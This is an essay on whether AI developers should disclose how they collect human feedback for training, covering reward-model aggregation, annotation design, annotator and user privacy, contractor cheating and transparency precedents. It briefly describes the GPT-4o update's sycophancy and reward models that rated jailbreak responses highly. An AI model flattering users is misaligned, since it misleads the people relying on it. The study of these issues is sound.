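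In response to misleading numbers, OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

### What numbers are good for

It would be a mistake to trust instinct over measurement because of the GPT-4o case. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Without measurements, whoever argues most confidently can decide whether a model launches, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can find a happy customer to support almost any argument.

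Written accounts can be just as selective as scores. Every sentence in OpenAI's post of 29 April may have been accurate, but the post left out the testers. A company that published long, thoughtful essays about how it settles disagreements could choose the cases that made it look wise. Outsiders can at least try to reproduce a benchmark score, though Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe their evaluations in too little detail for that.

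This is a good argument for publishing numbers, but it doesn't justify publishing only the flattering ones. An agreement rate is a number too, as is the count of prompts on which raters split six to four. The researchers could see the psychiatrists' disagreement because they calculated it. They then needed interviews to interpret the result, since 0.087 could equally have meant that the three psychiatrists were tired or careless.

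Agreement rates would become less informative if customers treated them as grades. A company could raise its rate by recruiting ten people from the same office with the same tastes. Its results would look like those of the unanimous evaluation, but only because it never asked the four people in ten who would have preferred the other model.

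## Arguments for publishing how feedback is collected

Two arguments support publishing more about how human feedback is collected, even when developers have understandable reasons not to. The argument from knowledge is that outsiders can't properly understand a model unless they know how its developer collected the judgements behind it. The argument from legitimacy is that a company that presents its model as reflecting human preferences should let people check whose preferences it means and how much it let those people decide. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they have different weaknesses and support publishing different things.

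### The argument from knowledge

This argument has three premises:

1. A finished model's behaviour depends on who judged its answers, what instructions they had, which answers they compared and how the developer combined their judgements.
2. Outsiders cannot recover these facts by studying the model.
3. People who study, regulate or rely on the model need some of these facts to understand its behaviour.

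If all three are true, developers have a reason to publish, though possible harms could outweigh it.

The first premise must mean that the same people, with the same opinions, can produce noticeably different models because of choices that nobody outside the company sees. It would be trivial if it meant only that every ingredient makes some difference. A mathematical result shows that this can happen, and experiments give some idea of how much it matters.

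### How a reward model counts votes

A reward model's input includes the answers but usually no information about the person who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from that input, such as the annotator's identity, income or reading of the instructions. When people disagree because of hidden context, the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. The paper proves that standard preference training then ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

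In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer when both the rival and the judge are picked at random. The reason it appears in preference training is fairly simple. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins:

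sum over rivals b of P(a preferred to b) = sum over rivals b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(ra − rb)))

Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance of beating each other answer, so an answer with more actual wins must end up with a higher score.

Take the nervous speaker again, with the warm answer A and the brief answer B, and add a third, C, which just tells the user to practise the slides. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators want sympathy and rank A over B over C, while the other 40 per cent want brevity and rank B over C over A. (These votes are invented too.) If annotators see each pair equally often, the win rates are:

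| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although most people put A first, so A beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that would win every two-way contest. Solving the equations puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer B to A about 58 per cent of the time, when they actually do so 40 per cent of the time.

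A would have won with a larger majority. If a share p of annotators hold the first ranking, A's total is 2p and B's is 2 − p, so A leads only when p is more than two thirds. With a 70–30 split, A wins by 1.4 to 1.3.

The developer could also have made A win by never showing anyone C, because A beats B 60–40 when only those two are compared. The annotators' preferences would be the same. If C appears equally often against A and B, then A and B tie when exactly half of all comparisons include C. B wins when more than half do, even though hardly anyone would call C the best answer.

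With the drift penalty β at 0.1 and all three answers equally likely at first, the finished chatbot would give B about 95 per cent of the time. Without C, as in the earlier example, it would give A about 98 per cent of the time. A user could not tell from the finished chatbot that both versions were trained on feedback from the same hundred people.

A developer could sensibly defend B as a compromise, since no annotator put it last and 40 per cent put A last. But B might equally have won by accident, because somebody added weak answers to the comparisons to give the annotators easy cases.

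### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes a fixed list of answers, unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a scoring function that can give any answer any score. No real project meets these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that the election analogy is strained, because a chatbot can produce a practically endless range of answers and the model changes while its developer collects data. The theorem therefore can't predict what any particular chatbot will do.

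The assumption that pairs are random is unrealistic, but that gives a developer little reason to keep its comparisons private. As the example with C shows, the result can depend on how often each pair appears. If the pairs aren't sampled uniformly, outsiders need to know more about them to interpret the scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the problem mostly disappears if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer. Preference training then ranks answers by their average value to people. Training can go wrong when a minority cares far more than the majority. The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot drops the subject, the majority gains a little convenience, but the poorer students lose information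 that could decide whether they can afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always detect such cases from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

They also found hidden context in a real dataset, the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 per cent of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7 per cent and the combined model 25.1 per cent. Anyone who tested only the combined model would find it moderately unsafe. The researchers could explain the result because Anthropic had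 recorded which question each annotator was answering.

### How much the design of the task matters

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) found that even the layout of the screen can change how people label text. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everybody read the same definitions but was randomly assigned to one of five screen layouts. Annotators marked 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech when both questions appeared on one screen, and 33.5 per cent when they judged their whole batch for hate speech before going through it again for offensive language. The share marked offensive ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 per cent across the layouts.

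Kern and colleagues then trained language models on the labels from each layout. On a common test set, the models' accuracy at spotting offensive language varied modestly, from 77.2 to 80.2 per cent, with offensive and inoffensive tweets weighted equally. These were small, older models classifying tweets, a very different task from comparing a chatbot's answers. But survey researchers have found that questions of opinion are more sensitive to wording than questions of fact, so there is little reason to expect judgements of tact to be more stable than judgements of hate speech. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a similar effect in sequential decision-making tasks, where changing the interface and people's training shifted the preferences they expressed while the underlying rewards stayed the same.

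The most direct evidence for chatbots comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven small models on the ratings. In one experiment, they used the same ratings each time and changed only how they handled disagreement among raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority rating. Training only on answers where all the raters agreed reduced toxicity about a sixth as much as training on every rating.

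Part of that gap may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers, so requiring full consensus leaves very little to train on. But averaging the ratings, which produces one record per answer as the majority rule does, did almost as well as keeping them all, so the majority rule probably lost something useful besides quantity. An AI model scored the results, and Ali and colleagues used only one broad topic, so the percentages would probably differ for a commercial chatbot.

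Quality control also affects the outcome. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated material about 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer that filters for consistency may also end up with a stricter chatbot.

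Some of that link may be built into the measurement, since an annotator who marks everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also point out that no consistency check can catch annotators reading the guidelines differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

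### Whether it matters who the annotators are

The evidence on annotators' backgrounds is more mixed. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant association between annotators' backgrounds and their labels. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used a pool of 550 people, with ten judging each of a large set of everyday dilemmas. The groups it compared favoured each type of action at similar rates. However, most of the people lived in the United States or Britain, and groups with similar averages can still contain a great deal of disagreement.

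These results don't undermine the first premise, but they affect what is worth publishing. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, switching from men's ratings to women's changed the toxicity score by 0.035, while switching from majority rule to individual ratings changed it by 0.084. This evidence is narrow, but it suggests that knowing how a developer combined annotators' ratings may be more useful to readers than knowing who the annotators were, which public debate about human feedback tends to focus on.

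Training annotators may matter more than their demographics. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which several employees of the Chinese developer Baichuan co-wrote, compared well-educated in-house annotators who had several rounds of training with people hired from the general public. Each group judged whether the first of two answers was better, worse or about the same. On 209 pairs, the groups gave the same verdict 70 per cent of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5 per cent of the time. An AI judge based mainly on GPT-4 then assessed 85 pairs. Its verdicts matched those of the trained annotators on 64 per cent of them and those of the outside annotators on 44 per cent.

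That 20-point gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary material, because staff focused on picking pairs where the two groups disagreed. When the groups agree, the AI matches both or neither, so those pairs don't add to the gap. The selection also means that comparing the 64 per cent with the earlier 70 per cent, as Yan and colleagues do in their main text, doesn't show that the AI agrees with experts less often than outside annotators do.

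Still, the comparison suggests that a developer that replaces outside annotators with an AI judge may be moving its chatbot towards the tastes of trained staff, even if no one intended that. It could also be getting better answers, since the pairs included mathematics and logic, where the trained group may have been right more often. The agreement figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so someone would have to examine the pairs and the training materials.

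### What outsiders can work out for themselves

The second premise is that outsiders can't infer the feedback process from the model. If the developer publishes the data, they can infer some of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In Anthropic's comparisons, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness judgements alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness judgements alone, but only 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two. A researcher who didn't know about the two sets of instructions could therefore have noticed that some information was missing, but couldn't have identified it.

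This kind of investigation requires the comparisons and, ideally, a record of which annotator made each one. *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of annotator bias, describes MultiPref as one of the few public collections that identify annotators, with four people judging each comparison. In the study's experiments, models trained with ordinary direct preference optimization on simulated labels containing known biases picked up the bias in every setting tested. Because the researchers planted the biases, this is evidence that training passes such biases on, but it doesn't show how common they are.

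It seems impossible to work out from the finished chatbot alone what annotators preferred or what they were told, because different histories lead to the same behaviour. If the chatbot nearly always gives the nervous speaker answer B, nine in ten annotators may have preferred B. It is also possible that six in ten preferred A and that C was also among the options, or that the guidelines told everyone to choose the shorter answer.

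### Is it enough to test the finished model?

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still reject the third premise. Customers use the chatbot, not the annotation project, and they can test whether it is rude, biased or unsafe. We don't usually demand to know how a calculator's designers settled their disagreements, and the sceptic argues that two chatbots that behave identically likewise deserve the same treatment, however they were developed.

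The sceptic is basically right about tasks with checkable answers. A company buying a chatbot to solve equations learns much more from a good test than from a description of the annotators. Even for matters of taste, a regulator who had to choose between records of how feedback was collected and a thorough test of the model should probably take the test, because later training can go wrong and produce a bad chatbot even if the annotators were careful.

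But tests of taste also need human judgements, which have the same problem. Kern and colleagues tested every model on labels from every layout, and the scores changed with the layout used for the test. On one of their two measures, the test layout made a bigger difference than the training layout. So when a company or an independent tester reports that a chatbot gave offensive replies 5 per cent of the time, the figure means little unless readers know who decided what was offensive and how. Output testing therefore shifts the need for process disclosure from the developer to the tester.

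Publishing how feedback is collected would also help testers know what to look for. If outsiders had known before the GPT-4o update that its training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they might have tested it for flattery. Testers would get similar leads from learning that an unusually large share of annotators were under 35, or that the guidelines rewarded admissions of uncertainty. Some leads will reveal no problem, but following them takes less work than testing at random a product that can discuss any topic.

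The cause of a fault matters most to whoever has to fix it, which is often the developer. But it matters to outsiders too, because anyone can download and retrain an open model, and academics try to learn general lessons from commercial ones. If they think a chatbot is curt because the public likes curtness, when the real cause is answer C, they will apply the wrong lesson to their next project.

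Another worry is that human feedback is becoming less important as developers rely more on checkable problems and AI judges. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is possible, but point out that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. The case for disclosure also applies to AI judges, because someone still decides whose judgments their verdicts should match.

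### The argument from legitimacy

Even a complete explanation of a chatbot's behaviour would leave open whether its developer had the right to make it behave that way, or to say that the public had. The argument from legitimacy starts from that second question:

1. A developer that describes its model as reflecting human preferences invites people to accept the model's behaviour because of those humans' judgement.
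2. Whether they should accept it on those grounds depends on the role the annotators played.
3. Outsiders cannot tell what the role was unless they know how the developer chose, instructed and checked the annotators, and how it combined their judgements.

A developer should therefore either publish enough to support the description or stop using it. This argument is narrower than the argument from knowledge because it applies only to developers that make such a claim.

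Accounts of chatbot training commonly mention human preferences. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls alignment with human preferences a cornerstone of developing language models, yet it recommends simplifying annotation by having a model score each answer. That may be good engineering, but readers who see the word "human" in an account of a chatbot's training can't assume that a person judged any particular answer.

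### Three jobs an annotator might do

Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for people who give feedback. They can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the people the chatbot will affect.

Each role annotators play calls for a different kind of project. A developer using annotators to extend its own judgement should choose people who think like its designers, test them against the designers' answers and drop those whose answers differ too much. Doing the same in a survey of public opinion would bias the results. High agreement among annotators is a good sign when they are copying the designers or reporting a fact. Coyne thinks it is the wrong measure when they represent a divided public, because a faithful sample should disagree about as much as the public does.

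Coyne discusses how to design these projects but not what to publish about them, so the disclosures in the table are inferences from that account.

| Annotators' role | What the developer can claim | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The chatbot behaves as the company wants | The guidelines, and how often annotators matched the designers |
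| Evidence about facts | The chatbot's answers are more likely to be correct | The annotators' expertise, and their accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | The chatbot reflects what a particular group thinks | How the developer sampled the group, the exact question, and how the votes split |
| Authority as representatives | The people affected had a say | How the developer chose the representatives, what it promised to accept, and when it overruled them |

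The requirements are lightest in the first row. A company that only wants to extend its own judgement doesn't need to show that its annotators resemble the public, because it doesn't claim that they do. The last row has the heaviest requirements, including a record of overruled verdicts, which few companies would want to publish.

The three answers to the nervous speaker show why the annotators' role has to be settled before their scores can be judged. If the annotators were there to extend the designers' judgement, and the designers prefer brevity, B is a fine result and the 60 per cent are irrelevant. If they were supplying evidence about public opinion, the developer should report that people are split and not claim that humans prefer either answer. If the developer had promised to follow the majority, A should win, and a reward model that ranks B first would break that promise even though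 nobody had overruled a vote.

### Checking a claim about human preferences

Coyne applies the distinction to the early papers, placing OpenAI's 2022 project in the first role because OpenAI admitted it was aligning its model to its researchers' preferences. Anthropic's looser approach, which relied on the wisdom of the crowd, comes closer to collecting evidence. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues in which the person running a system chooses which groups of annotators decide a case, and in what proportion.

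None of the commercial projects was entirely consistent. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests that it also wanted knowledge its staff lacked. Anthropic kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which made the judgements it was paying for less independent. Coyne considers these faults minor and accepts that the channel may have been necessary in practice. Vague instructions are a more widespread problem. If annotators are told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may try to guess company policy while another votes on principle, and the developer then combines their responses as if they had answered the same question.

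Coyne could find these inconsistencies because both companies had described what they did. Nobody could do the same with the system cards for GPT-5 or Claude 4. This is slightly unfair to the companies that were open, because they get criticised in detail while their less open successors do not.

Two recent projects both collected "preferences", but one asked people for their own opinions and the other asked them to apply a standard. Readers can tell the difference only because the teams described their instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who followed instructions to give their own opinion and not to apply anybody else's rubric. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators for a search product checked each answer for factual grounding,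 safety and format before comparing answers side by side. The platform was meant to match expert preferences, and the researchers wanted judgements to rest on accurate information instead of annotators' intuition.

The most serious abuse Coyne describes is misattribution, in which a company advertises one role and uses another. For example, a developer might say it deferred to representative members of the public when it had quietly removed everyone who disagreed with its staff. If the chatbot later does harm, the public appears to share the blame, although the company kept control throughout. No public evidence shows that a leading developer has done this deliberately, but outsiders couldn't detect it from the model, its scores or its behaviour policy, so the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring.

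### A company's right to set its product's manners

A natural objection to disclosure is that a chatbot belongs to the company that built it. A hotel may train its receptionists to be formal or chatty without consulting the public or explaining how it decided. If OpenAI or Anthropic wants its chatbot to use fewer emojis, that looks like the same sort of choice, and it wrongs nobody.

Coyne accepts much of this. Companies have property rights in their models, a reputation to protect, and may have an interest in free speech. On matters of style, they can properly use annotators as an extension of their own taste, since other people have no standing to insist on a different tone. This also benefits the public, because responsibility stays clearly with the company.

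The reply establishes a developer's right to decide, but not a right to tell people that somebody else decided. A newspaper can print whatever editorials it likes, but if it reports that 60 per cent of the country agrees with it, readers are entitled to ask who was polled and what the question was. A developer that wants to decide privately how its chatbot should behave can say, in one sentence, that its annotators apply the company's preferences. OpenAI said almost exactly that in 2022 without giving away any trade secrets.

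The hotel comparison also works less well for more serious subjects. Coyne recommends treating annotators as evidence about facts when judging whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a medicine, so their expertise matters rather than the company's taste. He recommends treating them as evidence about community standards when judging whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable. He favours giving representatives authority over political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer.

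That last recommendation is open to doubt. The election had a winner, and a representative panel might well vote for a chatbot that refuses to name him. Coyne answers that refusing is a political choice even when the fact is undisputed. A developer could reasonably reply that it shouldn't hold a vote on whether to tell users the truth. But that reply also commits the developer to a role, and it can publish that it treats the question as a matter of evidence or of company policy.

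Publishing the process would not make an illegitimate decision legitimate. If forty contractors chosen for agreeing with a company's researchers decide how a chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people about abortion, an accurate description may only make the arrangement look worse. Some companies therefore have a motive to withhold the details, even though legitimacy is also a reason to publish them. The argument from legitimacy doesn't require companies to expose individual annotators. Juries deliberate in private, and people accept their verdicts partly because the rules for choosing jurors and counting their votes are public.

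## What publication could harm

Publishing how a developer collects human feedback could expose annotators and chatbot users, and could make staff more guarded when they argue about a model's behaviour. It could also make the feedback worse by showing annotators how to pass quality checks without doing the work. A developer can choose to risk its own trade secrets, but these harms would fall largely on people who have no say in the decision.

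### Annotators' opinions

An annotator who spends a month judging whether posts about immigration, religion or sex are offensive leaves a long record of her opinions. This record can harm her only if someone can connect it to her. If a developer publishes each person's labels with their age, country and religion, an employer or former colleague who knows she worked on the project might recognise her and read all her judgements.

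Researchers have good reason to want such records, because they can't tell from majority labels alone how well those labels represent individual annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level. In a dataset that 82 people had labelled for emotion, the majority labels for disgust had a kappa below 0.3 with 27 of them. In another dataset, on whether texts were positive or negative, majority labels matched white annotators slightly better than Black annotators, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. Differences by gender and politics weren't statistically significant.

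Prabhakaran and colleagues urge researchers to release individual labels, "preferably in an anonymous fashion", and to add demographic information "when viable to do so responsibly". That condition matters because some groups in their own data are very small. Of the 1,481 people who labelled the positive and negative texts, four were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, two were Middle Eastern and one was non-binary. Anyone who knew that a non-binary acquaintance had taken part could find that person's labels, about 40 of them if they did an average share of the work. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't claim that anyone has been identified this way.

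Details that look harmless separately can identify someone in combination. Suppose a developer publishes each annotator's details using ten countries, five age bands, two genders and four levels of education, which makes 400 possible combinations. If annotators fell into these evenly and at random, about 91 per cent of a group of 40, roughly the number OpenAI hired in 2022, would have a combination that nobody else in the group shared. Among 1,000 annotators, the share would be about 8 per cent. Real annotators cluster in a few common categories, so most would share a combination with someone else, but those with unusual details could still be identified.

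A developer can avoid most of this by replacing names with random codes, leaving out demographic details and calculating any group differences itself. It should also set a minimum group size. If it reports that six of ten annotators preferred answer A, and that five of the nine men did, readers can work out that the only woman preferred A too. Prabhakaran and colleagues left groups of fewer than 50 out of their analysis because they had too little data on them, and a similar threshold would protect privacy. But the published results would then omit the smallest minorities, whose views are also easily lost in a majority vote.

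Some researchers already release less than they hold. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to recover a model's instructions from its internal activity, reports agreement only for its annotators as a group and doesn't identify them in the released data. For *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of what causes emotions in conversations, the researchers checked their files for new identifying details before release. The annotators were among the paper's authors, so readers know who might have made each label, but labels about the causes of somebody else's emotions are hardly sensitive.

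### Users' conversations

Preference data can also expose people who never agreed to label anything. On Project Lily, OpenAI's contractors rate replies to real ChatGPT conversations. They don't see usernames, but Constantin reports that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This summary can hint at where the person lives and how they have used ChatGPT. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, but warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

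Those weaknesses would matter much more if OpenAI published the conversations. Software can recognise a phone number fairly easily, but it may not flag "the only vet in our village", which identifies someone to everyone who lives there. Even a filter that caught 99 per cent of identifying details would leave 1,000 in a release of 100,000 conversations with one such detail each.

A developer that publishes a dataset can't recall every copy, though it can cut off a contractor's access to unpublished data. According to The Insider, ChatGPT conversations have appeared in Google searches because Google indexed chats that users had shared. OpenAI then switched off the feature involved. Those users had at least chosen to share something, whereas people whose chats end up in preference data may not know that anyone has read them.

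The safest measure is to publish comparisons based on prompts that don't come from users' private conversations. *PRISM* gave its annotators public texts and invented examples, and collected no private conversations. But invented prompts are probably tidier than real ones, so annotators may disagree about them less. A developer could instead ask users for permission, but it would have to ask specifically about publication, because someone who lets a company's reviewers read a chat about their divorce hasn't agreed to make it public.

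Concern for users is also a reason to tell them that people read their chats, and a company can hardly cite their privacy as a reason not to tell them who does. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies before it transfers their data, even if the recipient can't tell who they are. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had this duty from the moment it collected a conversation, whether or not its contractors could identify the user. The case did not involve OpenAI, and no court seems to have applied it to Project Lily.

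### Quality checks and how to beat them

Secrecy has a clearer purpose when it stops annotators from cheating. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do work that OpenAI wanted from people. Cox had seen internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Two of the three said people had been dismissed for this, and one said it happened "all the time". Some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Nobody has published how many contractors were caught or how many cheated without being caught.

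If annotators secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer collects AI feedback that it believes is human. The agreement rate may rise, because people who consult the same chatbot will tend to get the same verdict. Readers who see only the published rate could then wrongly conclude that the annotators agreed independently.

OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and never to explain their suspicions to the contractor, because "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." This is a sound reason for secrecy, since a contractor who knew the clues could delete the dashes and wait ten minutes before submitting. The press has now published all three clues, so they are probably less useful to OpenAI.

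Publication could also make control tasks, which test annotators' accuracy, less reliable. Suppose 50 of an annotator's 1,000 comparisons are control tasks. If she can recognise them, she can do those 50 carefully and guess the rest. She can then get a perfect test score even though 95 per cent of her labels are worthless.

Guesses weaken the training signal even when they favour neither answer. If 80 per cent of conscientious annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model trained on their votes should score A about 1.39 points higher. If a quarter of the annotators guess, A's share falls to 72.5 per cent and the gap to about 0.97. If that quarter instead deliberately choose the answer they think is worse, the gap falls to about 0.62. A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several companies, admitted to Cox that they sometimes guessed and sometimes deliberately chose the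 worse answer, but doubted that it mattered much when hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material. That is reasonable if the others are conscientious, but much less so if many of them reason the same way.

The rule against explaining suspicions also does harm, because an annotator who doesn't know the evidence can't answer it. OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, so the accusation depends heavily on a reviewer's impression. An annotator who types quickly and likes dashes may look suspicious without having used AI. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of Cox's sources, told him that it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, but did not explain how it confirms this.

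Developers could reduce both problems by publishing how many people they remove and whether those people can appeal, while keeping the current clues and control tasks secret. They could release old control tasks after replacing them, as exam boards do with past papers. The same approach would work for entry tests, which applicants could rehearse if the current versions were public.

None of this justifies hiding annotation guidelines. Annotators have to read them, so any annotator inclined to cheat already has a copy. Publishing an instruction to prefer brief answers, for example, doesn't help anyone pretend to have compared two answers. If a developer's guidelines also describe how it detects cheating, it can move that material to a separate document.

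### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Publication could also harm developers' own staff, who may argue less freely if they expect outsiders to read what they said. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives contained typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

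Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used the surprise to test whether he was right. They studied the 19 people then on the committee, over the four years before and four years after. They counted how often each member spoke, asked a question or cited a number, and used software to sort the members' words into 40 topics. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately: the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, and the more spontaneous debate on interest rates.

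A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the economy changed and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. The researchers therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a newcomer has more reason to worry about how a transcript will look. Changes in the economy or the editing should affect both groups about equally.

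| Measure | Change for all members | Extra change for newer members | Same test with a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy debate | +45% | +78% | −27% |
| Statements made, policy debate | −16% | −34% | −19% |
| Questions asked, policy debate | −29% | −52% | −24% |

The third column compares a member with a colleague who had 20 more years' experience in the Federal Reserve, and gives the difference as a percentage of the average before the change. For the last column, the researchers repeated this comparison on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990.

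Newer members apparently prepared more once they knew the public would read the transcripts. They cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. In the policy debate, they spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. They also became less likely to dissent from Greenspan's proposals, but this result is the weakest. The researchers predicted dissent from the topics a member discussed, and the effect was not statistically significant when they instead used a record of dissent compiled by reading the transcripts.

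The evidence of extra preparation also has a weakness. The increase in numbers cited during the economic discussion was as large with the false date as with the real one. None of the false-date results in the table was statistically significant, and Hansen and colleagues attribute this one to noise. They may well be right, since the share of time newer members spent on data rose by 24 per cent after the real change and did not rise after the false one. Still, the result leaves some doubt about how much more newer members prepared.

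The researchers weighed preparation against conformity by measuring members' influence, roughly as a search engine ranks web pages. Members score highly if other influential members later talk about the topics they raised. Newer members' influence rose after the change, including their influence on Greenspan, so the researchers conclude that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. They don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and members can take up a colleague's topic without making a better decision.

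### Central bankers and chatbot designers

Like the committee, the staff who decide how a chatbot should behave are a small group of specialists whose judgements affect millions of people. Newcomers to either group have reputations to build. The doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025 were the kind of tentative remark that Greenspan wanted to protect. A tester who expects her comment that a model seems "slightly off" to be published under her name may wait until she can prove it, and by then the model may have launched.

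But members of the committee are public officials who expect scrutiny. They meet eight times a year, and Hansen and colleagues think the members take most of their decisions seriously enough to discuss them in formal meetings. A company's employees can move an awkward argument to a private call. They may also worry less about looking foolish than about providing evidence to someone suing their employer. Publication could therefore silence employees more than it did the central bankers, or move the real discussion somewhere that leaves no record.

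The delay was also very long by the standards of AI. A developer that followed the same rule would publish its discussion of the April 2025 update in 2030. A shorter delay would be more useful to outsiders, but staff would be more likely to still be in the same jobs, competing with the same rivals for promotion, when the developer published their words.

More importantly, the Federal Reserve published nearly everything its members said, under their names, and few disclosures about human feedback would be like that. The study is good evidence against publishing transcripts of developers' internal arguments, but it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing how often annotators agree. Annotators mostly work alone and anonymously, so they have no reputation to protect by conforming.

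The Bank of England's compromise suits developers better. Its interest-rate committee usually spends one day debating freely and the next reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and keeping the first day private. A developer could publish its decision on a disputed guideline, with the main reasons for and against, and leave out who said what. This might well encourage preparation, since someone would have to write the reasons down. It would also give the company more control over how the argument looks to outsiders.

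### Tidy accounts and false confidence

That control also creates the risk that outsiders will trust an account written to impress them. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that seeing a system lets people know how it works and govern it. They set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal, and ask whether opening a "black box" would be enough even if it were possible.

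Publishing details about human feedback could make readers more confident in wrong conclusions. Hospital staff who read a developer's medical guidelines may conclude that the developer's chatbot follows them, although later training could have weakened their effect. A journalist may attribute a low agreement rate among raters to carelessness when the questions were hard.

Companies could also publish material mainly for show. A developer might release a polished 20-page guide for annotators while its contractors worked from 200 pages of amendments, or describe a careful procedure for settling disputes that its managers skipped whenever a deadline was close. Such material could mislead even if every sentence were true of some project at some time. No public evidence shows that a leading developer has done this with its annotation guidelines, but Hansen and colleagues found that central bankers'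 meetings became more scripted when the public could read the transcripts.

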